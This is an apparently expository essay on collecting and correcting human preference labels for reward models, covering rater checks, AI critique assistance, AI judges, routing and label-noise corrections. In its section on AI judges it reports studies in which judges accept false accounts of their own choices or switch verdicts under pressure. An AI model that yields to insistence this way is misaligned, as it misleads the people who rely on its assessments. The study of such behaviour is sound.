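| Number of checks | Correct answers needed to pass | Guessers who pass | 75% raters who fail |
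|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 44% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 22% |
| 40 | 26 | 4% | 5% |

Telling a rater who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time would take about 860 checks, so this method is much better at catching guessers than at ranking competent people. Easier questions reduce the number of checks needed. If an attentive rater gets 98% of them right, eight checks with one mistake allowed will stop 96% of guessers. But easy questions test only attention, so someone who reads just enough to spot a dangerous answer will pass them all and still miss the hidden error in B.

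### What the bonus should depend on

A developer can pay a fixed bonus to every rater above a pass mark or pay each rater in proportion to the share of checks they pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare these schemes by the developer's loss, meaning how much worse it does than if it could observe each rater's care directly. They prove that with n checks, the loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√(n log n) for a pass mark and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size under a pass mark and 25% under proportional pay.

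The pass mark does worse than proportional pay because raters adjust to it. With more checks, a rater's result depends less on luck, so the rater can put in less effort and aim just above the mark with little risk of missing it. Proportional pay rewards every improvement, and the researchers prove that no other scheme can make the loss shrink at a faster rate.

These results come from proofs and simulations, not from an experiment with paid raters. They also depend on raters disliking uncertain pay. If raters cared only about their average earnings, a suitable proportional bonus would remove the loss, however few checks there were. The results are a reasonable argument for proportional bonuses, but they assume that the checks reward the right thing.

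### Learning the answer key

A rater who loses a bonus for failing check questions learns something about what the employer wants. If the answer key favours longer answers, a sensible rater will start choosing longer answers. Because good checks look like any other pair, the rater has to do this on every pair, so a mistake in the key spreads further when the checks are better hidden.

Liu, Cai and colleagues check raters using the pairs about which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth. Some of the answers used to check raters may therefore be wrong, and the researchers suggest that human experts filter the selection. Without that step, a reward model trained to score confident prose highly could influence which raters get paid, and the next reward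 model would be trained on those raters' labels.

Employers can produce the same pressure without an answer key. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* found that online workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. This works well if most people can find the right answer. But it also rewards raters for hiding unusual preferences on matters of taste, and for not reporting errors that most other raters miss.

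If raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, one of the roles Coyne describes, they should match the designers, and an answer key written by the designers is a fair test. But the developer can't then cite raters' high scores on that key as independent evidence that people like the model's answers.

### More time and clearer guidelines

There is less evidence on whether giving raters more time helps. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, tripling the time made people somewhat better at assessing documents, but their task did not include comparing AI answers.

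*Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, gave its raters much more time than the hurried workers in the union survey had. Its 29 professional raters each compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one set every 12 minutes, and could use any tools to check facts. Two raters first judged each prompt separately. If they disagreed too often, they discussed the case and could refer it as far up as the algorithm's developers. The project also used specialist assignments and repeated review, so it can't show how much the extra time contributed.

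Discussion makes raters agree more. *EditScore* (2025), which concerns edited images, found that having two raters discuss their rankings improved agreement by 12.12% on one criterion, whether an edit was consistent with the original. Some increase is almost inevitable, since people who discuss a choice tend to converge even when the more persuasive one is wrong. A more reassuring result is that the rankings from a single pair of raters matched the majority of the whole expert pool over 97% of the time.

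Clearer guidelines can help at little extra cost. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models on questions about images and text, paid experts $250 an hour, but they still had trouble agreeing on which answers were correct or better. They agreed more when told to focus on major errors and omissions. This kind of instruction probably settles many disputes over small slips, but it does so by changing what the raters judge, so the labels are less useful for users who care about such slips.

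Some disagreement remains even when raters have good instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained raters following a structured procedure often could not say confidently which answer was better. The project's reward models still improved substantially on every benchmark when trained on verified labels with clear guidelines. Verification and guidelines were used together, so either could account for most of the improvement.

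### Are experts more accurate?

Experts should help most where effort alone doesn't, as with the error that only a tax lawyer would recognise. But experts often disagree too. The specialists who compared research reports disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs, so a developer who buys one expert label per pair still gets only one person's opinion.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares labels from ordinary crowdworkers with labels from screened experts, using MultiPref and another dataset. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked the AI models in exactly the same order. A ranking averages over many answers, so when there are only a few models, even fairly different labels can produce the same order. A reward model learns from individual labels, so identical rankings are weak evidence that the two groups' labels would train similar reward models.

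The disagreement does not show that the experts were right. Some of it must be chance, since two small panels from the same pool would also disagree on many pairs. To measure the experts' advantage, researchers would have to ask both groups to judge pairs whose correct answers had been established in some other way, such as by a proof or a test. The result would apply only to questions of fact.

### A few careful labels or many hasty ones?

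Suppose a careful label takes 12 minutes at $50 an hour and a hasty one takes five minutes at $15. The careful label costs $10 and the hasty one $1.25, so $10,000 buys either 1,000 careful labels or 8,000 hasty ones. Suppose also that 10% of the careful labels and 30% of the hasty ones flip at random (these rates are invented).

The information in a label is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², as given earlier, where ε is the share of labels that flip. This is 0.64 for a careful label and 0.16 for a hasty one, so a careful label carries as much information as four hasty ones. Since a careful label costs eight times as much, the developer should buy hasty labels and rely on the reward model to average out the errors.

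The answer changes if the developer needs the right label for each pair, as when building a test set. A majority of five raters who are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time, and it takes nine of them to match one rater who is right 90% of the time. Nine hasty labels cost $11.25, slightly more than one careful label.

It changes much more if the hasty raters share a bias. In the example where the longer answer gets a head start, hasty raters chose the better answer 28% of the time and patient raters 79%. The 8,000 hasty labels would then train the reward model to rank answers in the wrong order with great confidence, so they would not be worth buying at any price.

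Aouad and colleagues' scaling result strengthens the case for careful labeling in large datasets. If the achievable gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, then cutting 300,000 labels to 75,000 lowers it by only about 6%. Random errors also do little harm at that scale, because their effect is like that of having fewer labels. A developer with hundreds of thousands of labels would therefore gain little by buying more or removing random errors. Spending more per label makes sense mainly if it removes errors that raters share, and extra time won't do that if the raters lack the necessary knowledge.

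### Whom do experts represent?

An accountant can tell whether an answer about tax is correct, but may prefer one that someone filing their first return can't follow. Expert labels can therefore be more accurate about tax law and still make the reward model worse at recognising a useful explanation, even if every expert is careful and honest.

Hiring only experts also changes whose tastes the reward model learns. Specialists may share professional habits, such as a liking for technical terms or many caveats, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. For a tax question, a developer can limit this problem by asking an accountant only whether the answer is right, and asking people who have never filed a return whether they could use it.

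## Can AI assistance or AI judges make up for what raters miss?

Hiring experts is expensive, and even experts overlook errors. A language model can read both answers in seconds. Some developers use one to point out possible faults to raters before they choose an answer. Others use one as an AI judge, which chooses instead of a person.

### From searching to verifying

The error in answer B takes four minutes to find. Suppose a model reads B first and writes a critique that quotes the faulty sentence and explains what is wrong with it. The rater then only has to check one claim, which might take thirty seconds, instead of searching the whole answer.

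In the earlier example, 73 of 100 hurried raters chose B. If 60% of those 73 check the critique and change their minds, A gets 71 votes, and the reward model scores A 0.9 points above B instead of 1 point below. If the critique instead describes a fault that A doesn't have, and 60% of the 27 raters who would have chosen A believe it, A gets only 11 votes. Hiring more raters wouldn't correct this error, because they would all read the same critique.

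OpenAI ran the early experiments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list the faults in summaries of long passages. Each passage had a summary by a model, one by a person, and one in which a person had planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by the model. Neither group had a time limit.

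Raters with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted raters, so the assisted raters weren't simply accepting more false complaints. Assisted raters found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average score of 4.9 out of 7, while unassisted raters found fault with 54% and gave an average of 5.6.

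Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. This may be partly because, as Saunders and colleagues found, the model was better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining what was wrong with them. They had first tried helping raters compare answers, the judgement that produces preference labels, but found this harder to work with.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs. Knowing where the bug was made it easier to tell a good critique from one that merely sounded good. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF, so this tool for correcting raters still depends on their judgments.

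The contractors who reviewed code without help had a median of five years' Python experience and took around fifty minutes per program, yet they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. But CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique and could delete or add comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

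The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who could see the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem, while the 6% apparently has no such restriction. The result is still good evidence that critic models can find errors that a first rater missed in ordinary training data.

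Neither team tested whether better fault-finding leads to a better policy. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which a reward model would also learn.

### Raters who defer to the assistant

Whether AI assistance improves a rater's judgement depends on which parts of it the rater sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups and looked at the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence levels.

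Raters did best overall when the assistant showed them only search results and quotations. When the assistant's verdict was right, raters who saw only this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Overall, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did no better than unaided raters.

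The best kind of help also changed with practice. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the full output with a verdict and confidence level lowered accuracy.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. They also tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

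Raters don't always defer to AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal cases caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and people working with the assistant generally did better than either alone. Raters' attitudes toward AI may also matter. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who liked AI less were more accurate when correcting its labels, because they left fewer of its errors in place.

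Raters' deference to AI is harder to detect on matters of taste. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that an AI's suggestions influenced crowdworkers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task. Such a task has no correct answer that would reveal a bad suggestion, so a label attributed to a person may reflect the AI's opinion. Contractors who secretly ask a chatbot create the same problem, and the developer doesn't know which labels to distrust.

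As a precaution, *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed the AI's label only after people had given their own. A developer collecting preference labels could record each rater's choice before and after they read a critique, to measure how often the critique changes it. This loses some of the time that AI assistance saves, because the rater first has to judge both answers unaided.

### How good are AI judges?

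An AI judge receives a prompt, two answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict. Human raters can get tired or lose pay for taking too long, but an AI judge has neither constraint. Developers can train a reward model on its verdicts or use them directly as the reward.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models in about 541,000 judgements. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, the older GPT-4o gave the correct verdict 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 96% of the time. On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, all 21 models scored between 79% and 85%. Much of this narrowing probably comes from the labels, because being right does little to raise a better judge's score when the raters it must match are inconsistent or wrong.

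The judges varied widely in position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost none, but Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair judge. Developers can reduce this bias by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. Answer length had very little influence on any of the 21 models' choices, though Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions.

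Models may also favour their own writing, as *ACT as Human* (2025) warns. This is hard to measure because a model's own answer may be the better one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore used the combined verdicts of three models as a standard of quality. People agreed with that standard on 74 of 100 sampled pairs, so some apparent favouritism could come from errors in the standard.

Wu found that people rarely noticed when their choices had been swapped, and gave fifteen AI judges a similar test. After each judge chose between two answers and gave its reasons, the experimenter thanked it for preferring the other answer and asked why that one was better. Nine judges almost always objected, accepting the false account at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

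The judges had an advantage over the people in Wu's study because the conversation still contained the judges' original choice and reasons. When Wu asked at the start for a choice without reasons, four judges accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every swap, so some models could apparently reread the answers and work out what they had meant.

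Explicit pressure was much more effective. When the experimenter described the judge's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the median judge changed its choice 91% of the time. This figure covers thirteen judges because a coding error invalidated the condition for the other two.

The 91% is a reason to keep the developer's own opinion out of the instructions. It also raises a concern about conversations in which a user insists on a false belief, because that insistence may influence the judge that is supposed to evaluate it. It is not an error rate for AI-generated labels, since in ordinary labelling nobody argues with the judge after its verdict.

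### Consistent judges can still be wrong

An AI judge that always chose the longer answer would pass every consistency test but miss the error in B, as would a rater with the same habit. It would choose the same answer if the order were swapped, and its preferences would never form a cycle.

Two of the models that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had retest scores of at least 0.95 but strong position biases. The researchers had set the models' randomness as low as possible, so high retest scores were unsurprising.

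*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the consistency of AI judges and people. The judges compared every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders. When one model had written all six answers, which made them hard to tell apart, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of pairs, while the figure for people was 33%.

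This doesn't show that an AI judge is more consistent than a person. Different people judged the two orders, so the 33% includes ordinary disagreement between raters, and 67% agreement between two people is unremarkable. A fair comparison would have the same person judge both orders, with enough time in between to forget their first choice.

AI judges seem to agree with one another more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, while two people did so 44% of the time. Most of the people's disagreements involved ties, and they gave opposite verdicts in only 10% of cases.

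Agreement among AI judges doesn't prove that they are right, because it can come from shared habits. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but followed a pattern that the annotators did not share. This difference doesn't prove the judges wrong, since the annotators disagreed so much that their average score was a noisy standard.

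A more direct test is to change an answer and see whether the judge's verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges this way, with some edits that changed only style and others that changed meaning. People decided which version should win. The steadiest judges scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. They usually detected when a claim had become broader but mostly missed when it had become more definite. Such a judge might not change its verdict if a cautious "may" in answer B became a false "does".

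AI judges do better when people can define what to look for. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with research-integrity norms, three people labelled 997 responses with the same rubric that the judges used. GPT-5.5 matched their consensus 90.8% of the time. Measuring this agreement still required human labels, which are useful for checking a judge only if the labellers were careful.

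### Writing the criteria down

Instead of collecting thousands of choices, a developer can write down what a good answer should do. Under Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model judges answers against written principles. A rubric is more specific. It lists criteria for the judge to score separately and a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a judge scores the running pair out of 5 on three criteria:

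| | Accuracy | Detail | Clarity | Total | Total if accuracy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Answer B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

The judge has found the error, but B still wins unless the developer gives accuracy more weight. The rubric makes the developer's choice of weights visible, which is an improvement on a rater who weighs everything privately, but it doesn't show which weights are right.

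Adding up scores may be the wrong rule. Many people would say that no amount of clarity makes up for a dangerous answer. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that when evaluators follow complicated rules, the best weighted sum can predict their overall scores about as badly as guessing. They cite a study of priorities for kidney transplants in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple sum can't express. Their alternative assumes only that improving on one criterion never lowers the overall score, and learns the rest from evaluators' judgements, so it still needs the overall human verdicts that a rubric might have replaced.

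A judge can also write its own rubric. Feng and colleagues found that this reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1% and inconsistency across whole rankings by 11.0%, but nobody had checked whether the judge's criteria matched what users cared about. *Skywork-Reward-V2* kept people more involved by giving its AI judges nearly the same guidelines as its human raters, along with up to eight labelled examples from its trusted data.

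### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can replace both the rater and the AI judge. It checks the final number in a maths solution against a known answer, or runs code against a set of tests. If the running example had an answer key, the program would give A full marks and B none, however confident B sounded.

People still choose what counts as correct. The two easy tests that Wen's team used as a reward were a poor standard. A thorough set would have been better, but someone has to think of the cases to cover.

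A correct answer may also be a poor sign of the quality the developer wants. In the study of legal reasoning, models predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and the quality of their reasoning was essentially unrelated to whether their predictions were correct. Rewarding correct predictions would therefore have reinforced lucky guesses about as readily as good legal arguments.

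### Sending only some comparisons to people

A developer can let an AI judge handle most cases and ask people about the rest. The improvement over using AI alone is

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

Jain and colleagues sent human raters the 280 of their 1,918 sentences (14.6%) on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The raters' majority answer was right on 71.3% of these sentences and the AI's on 60.5%, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points. Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on a wider range of questions, with much less success.

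| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Uncertain cases sent to people | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| Same, with AI assistance | 91.3% | 69.3% |

Jain's results are probably a little too favourable. The team chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences they also used to measure the result. The assisted raters also worked later than the unaided ones and came from a pool that had already practised the task. In the final round, practised raters without assistance brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, so practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

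Xu's gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four questions out of 952, too few to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions those were. On questions about detecting deception, its confidence did no better than chance, although people and the model often made different mistakes there.

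The researchers also had the model divide questions into smaller tasks and send people those where its confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages but did not help detect deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model created tasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

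Both studies used questions with right answers, so they don't show how well routing would work for preference labels. The pairs an AI judge is unsure about will often be close ones, where people are also least reliable. If the judge confidently prefers B because, like the raters, it favors polished prose, no person will see the pair. Developers should also send people a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts and give them enough time to check it.

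### Which tasks still need human preference labels?

Developers don't need preference labels when a program can check whether an answer is correct and correctness is most of what users want. This covers calculations, many programming tasks with thorough tests, and requirements such as a word limit. The AI in Jain's study was already more accurate than a typical rater at checking facts, so human effort is better spent on uncertain claims and audits than on labelling everything.

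There is no answer key for tone, sympathy or the right amount of detail. An AI judge can predict what people will like, but it learned their tastes from what people wrote and chose, and only new human judgements can show where its predictions are wrong. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is convincing when users judge answers to their own questions, but less so when a paid rater guesses what a stranger wanted. A program with an answer key could mark B wrong, but only a beginner could say whether A's two terse lines were useful.

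## Can flawed labels be corrected after they are collected?

Many developers have large sets of preference labels that they know are flawed. Replacing them would be expensive, so researchers have devised ways to correct the labels or adjust training to account for their flaws. Every correction assumes something about how the raters went wrong, and some corrections make the reward model worse when that assumption is false.

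### Random flips at a known rate

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same chance ε of having flipped. Random flips shrink the score gaps that a reward model learns. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a loss that undoes the shrinkage:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary loss for the label as recorded, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss for the opposite label. To see why this works, write L₊ for the ordinary loss on the true label and L₋ for the loss on its reverse. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the corrected loss averages

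{(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] + ε · [(1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊]} / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] · L₊ / (1 − 2ε) = L₊

The L₋ terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so the corrected loss equals the clean-label loss on average. In the earlier example, flips at ε = 0.2 turned a true preference of 90% into 74%. The corrected loss brings the reward model's prediction back to (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 90%.

The correction can't restore the information that the flips destroyed, so the developer still needs the extra labels that random flips require, as Chowdhury and colleagues confirm. The correction also makes memorising more dangerous. With the ordinary loss, a label's effect on the scores shrinks towards zero as the reward model comes to agree with it. The corrected loss adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to every label's effect, which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2, so the effect never shrinks to zero. A network large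 enough to memorise individual labels could keep widening the score gap between the two responses in each comparison until the developer stops training.

To test the method, the researchers trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels. Policies trained through an ordinary reward model scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.94 for the corrected loss and 0.99 for clean labels. The test favours the method because the researchers flipped the labels exactly as the formula assumes. They also applied the correction to Anthropic's dialogue data, training policies directly on the labels and setting ε at 0.1. Training improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 51.2% with the correction and 45.8% without it.

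The theory assumes that developers know the flip rate ε, but in practice they have to choose it. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on labels kept out of training. Setting ε too high exaggerates every preference. If no labels have flipped and the developer assumes that 20% have, a true preference of 75% is estimated as 92%.

The correction does more harm when errors tend to favor one response. In an earlier example, 72% of hurried raters chose B because its length gave it an advantage. Correcting for 20% random flips would raise that to 87%, because the formula moves every majority further from an even split, whether or not the majority is right.

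*When Human Preferences Flip* drops the assumption that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label. It estimates each pair's chance of a flip from the length of the answers, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the model currently scores them. If the estimate passes 50%, training favours the answer that the rater rejected. This is more realistic, since raters probably make more mistakes on long or difficult pairs. But the method uses only the size of the difference in length, not which answer is longer, so it can allow for raters who err more often when lengths differ but not for raters whose errors favour the longer answer.

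### Raters of unequal reliability

A single flip rate doesn't account for some raters being more careful than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed a similar problem in patient records, where observers make errors and the true answers are unknown. Their method estimates each observer's error rates and the true answers together.

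A developer could start by treating the majority preference label for each pair as correct and measuring how often each rater matches it. The developer would then re-estimate which label is probably correct for each pair, giving more weight to raters who matched more often, and keep updating the match rates and labels in turn until the estimates settle.

Suppose that three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The best one chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

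(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

So A is better with probability 80%, although it lost the vote two to one.

The raters' accuracies can be estimated from how often each pair agrees. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the most accurate rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. Only one set of accuracies above 50% fits these three rates, so enough labels would identify the most accurate rater without an answer key.

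This requires several raters per pair, which many datasets lack. CrowdBT, a pairwise form that *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes, needs less overlap because it builds on the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that rater k chooses A is

η · P(A over B) + (1 − η) · P(B over A)

where η is that rater's reliability. A rater with η = 1 follows the scores, one with η = 0.5 guesses, and one with η = 0 always chooses as if the scores were reversed. The scores connect different pairs, so raters can be compared even if they judged different ones.

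Other versions multiply the score gap by each rater's precision. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that a rater with very low precision chooses almost at random, so those choices count for little. A low η describes a rater who clicks carelessly even on obvious pairs, while a low precision describes one who struggles mainly with close pairs.

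These methods for estimating rater reliability work best when the same items are compared many times, as in the two examples in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Chatbot Arena and an image compression contest. But most answers in a preference dataset appear in only a few comparisons, so a reward model would have to supply their scores. Any mistake the model had already learned would then affect the estimates of which raters are reliable.

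All of these methods fail when most raters share a bias. Suppose that two raters always choose the longer answer, a third is right 90% of the time, and the longer answer is better in half of all pairs. The first two always agree with each other, and the third agrees with each of them half the time. The only accuracies that fit these agreement rates are 100% for the first two and 50% for the third. The methods would therefore discard the one useful rater, and collecting more labels would only reinforce the error.

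People with unusual tastes face a similar risk. Ghafouri and colleagues write that RLHF assumes, among other things, that combining the votes of raters who disagree recovers a true signal, and they argue that this holds only to varying degrees. Where it fails, a rater whose preferences differ from the others' looks unreliable.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The 227 raters in MultiPref had an average reliability of 0.65, on a scale where someone choosing at random among A, B and a tie would score 0.33. The lowest scores came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs, so those scores are poor evidence of carelessness. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as a separate rater. Training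 on the corrected labels still improved most results there, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't come from identifying reliable raters.

### Subtracting the effect of length

If a developer knows that a feature misleads raters, they can remove its effect from the scores. Length is the usual target because it is easy to measure. In an earlier example, a quarter of ratings went to the longer answer regardless of quality, and the reward model learned a bonus of 0.32 for the better answer and 0.52 for the longer one. Subtracting 0.52 from the longer answer's score leaves the answers ranked by quality alone.

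In real answers, length and useful content are harder to separate. Suppose that every 100 extra words raise the score by 0.5 on average, with 0.3 coming from useful content and 0.2 from the raters' habit of favoring longer answers. A developer who measures how scores rise with length will find 0.5 and may subtract all of it. If so, a typical 100 words of useful explanation will add nothing to the score, and slightly less useful text will lower it.

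To subtract only 0.2, the developer needs evidence from outside the dataset. They could, for example, ask raters to compare answers with padded copies that add no information. Any advantage for the padded copies would be a fair estimate of the habit, at least for that kind of padding.

Adjusting for length can change a result substantially. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for length. One policy that Huang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 won 12.3% of comparisons before the adjustment and 28.6% after it, presumably because its answers were short. Both figures come from the same answers and verdicts. The adjusted figure is fairer if the judge favored longer answers merely for their length, but not if the short answers left out something that users needed.

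### Using response times

People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so the time they take might supply the strength that a preference label leaves out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, derive an estimate from the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a rate v until it reaches a boundary b. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

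average choice / average decision time = v / b

With b at 2, the model gives these figures:

| Strength of preference for A (v) | Share who choose A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 98% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 1.0 |

Doubling a strong preference nearly halves the response time but hardly affects the vote, whereas doubling a weak one changes the vote noticeably and the response time very little. Li and colleagues find the same pattern in theory and in simulations, where response times helped considerably with strong preferences but added little for weak ones.

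Response times therefore help least on close pairs, where the order of the answers is most in doubt. They can still help indirectly by indicating how strong other preferences are. If raters strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared B with C.

Averages require several responses to the same pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get around this by training a model to predict the average time for each pair. Mistakes in that prediction would normally distort the scores, so they use the squared loss

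[Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t]²

where Y is the choice, T the time the rater took, t the predicted average time, r₀ a rough estimate of the score gap from choices alone, and r the gap that the reward model is learning. If t is slightly too high, r · t is too large and (T − t) · r₀ is too small by nearly the same amount, so the errors almost cancel. The method outperformed choices alone on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. The theory assumes that the drift-diffusion model is right and that all raters share the same reward function.

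This approach is unreliable when raters work at different speeds, because the estimate is v / b. A hurried rater has a low b and so appears to feel more strongly. If v is 0.5, the estimate is 0.25 for the patient rater in the earlier example and 0.67 for the hurried one, although they hold the same opinion. Treating speed as conviction can also give a mistaken choice more weight. A rater who misses the hidden error in answer B may choose B within a minute, while one who finds it needs at least four minutes to choose A.

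*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) accounts for differences in speed between raters by comparing each rater's times only with that rater's other times. It ranks a small group of choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to assign larger reward gaps to the faster ones. Only the order matters, so a single very long pause has little effect. In simulations, the method matched an ordinary reward model with 61% to 83% of the data.

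Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, using three possible signs of a strong preference, and tested the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Using agreement among the four raters who judged each pair raised the score by 3.0 percentage points. Using the raters' own statements that a preference was clear or slight raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because MultiPref's raters also had to judge separate qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision.

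That explanation is plausible, but most rating jobs with long answers would have a similar problem, since reading and checking facts take time however strong the preference is. The result for agreement is more encouraging, although measuring agreement requires four labels per pair. The ordinary reward model in this test used the same four labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether a developer should collect four labels on each pair or one label on four times as many pairs. The method would also treat a bias shared by all four raters as a strong preference.

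### Predicting a range of scores

A distributional reward model, the kind that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for divided raters, gives each answer an average score μ and a spread σ. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance that A beats B is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

A reward model can learn how widely people's scores for an answer spread from how often the answer beats different rivals. Suppose a divisive answer and a bland one both have an average score of 0, but the divisive one has a spread of 3 and the bland one has none. Against a rival with an average of 1 and a spread of 1, the bland answer wins 16% of the time and the divisive one 38%. If the rival's average is −1 instead, the bland answer wins 84% of the time and the divisive one 62%. The divisive answer's chances depend less on the rival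 because some people love it and others hate it.

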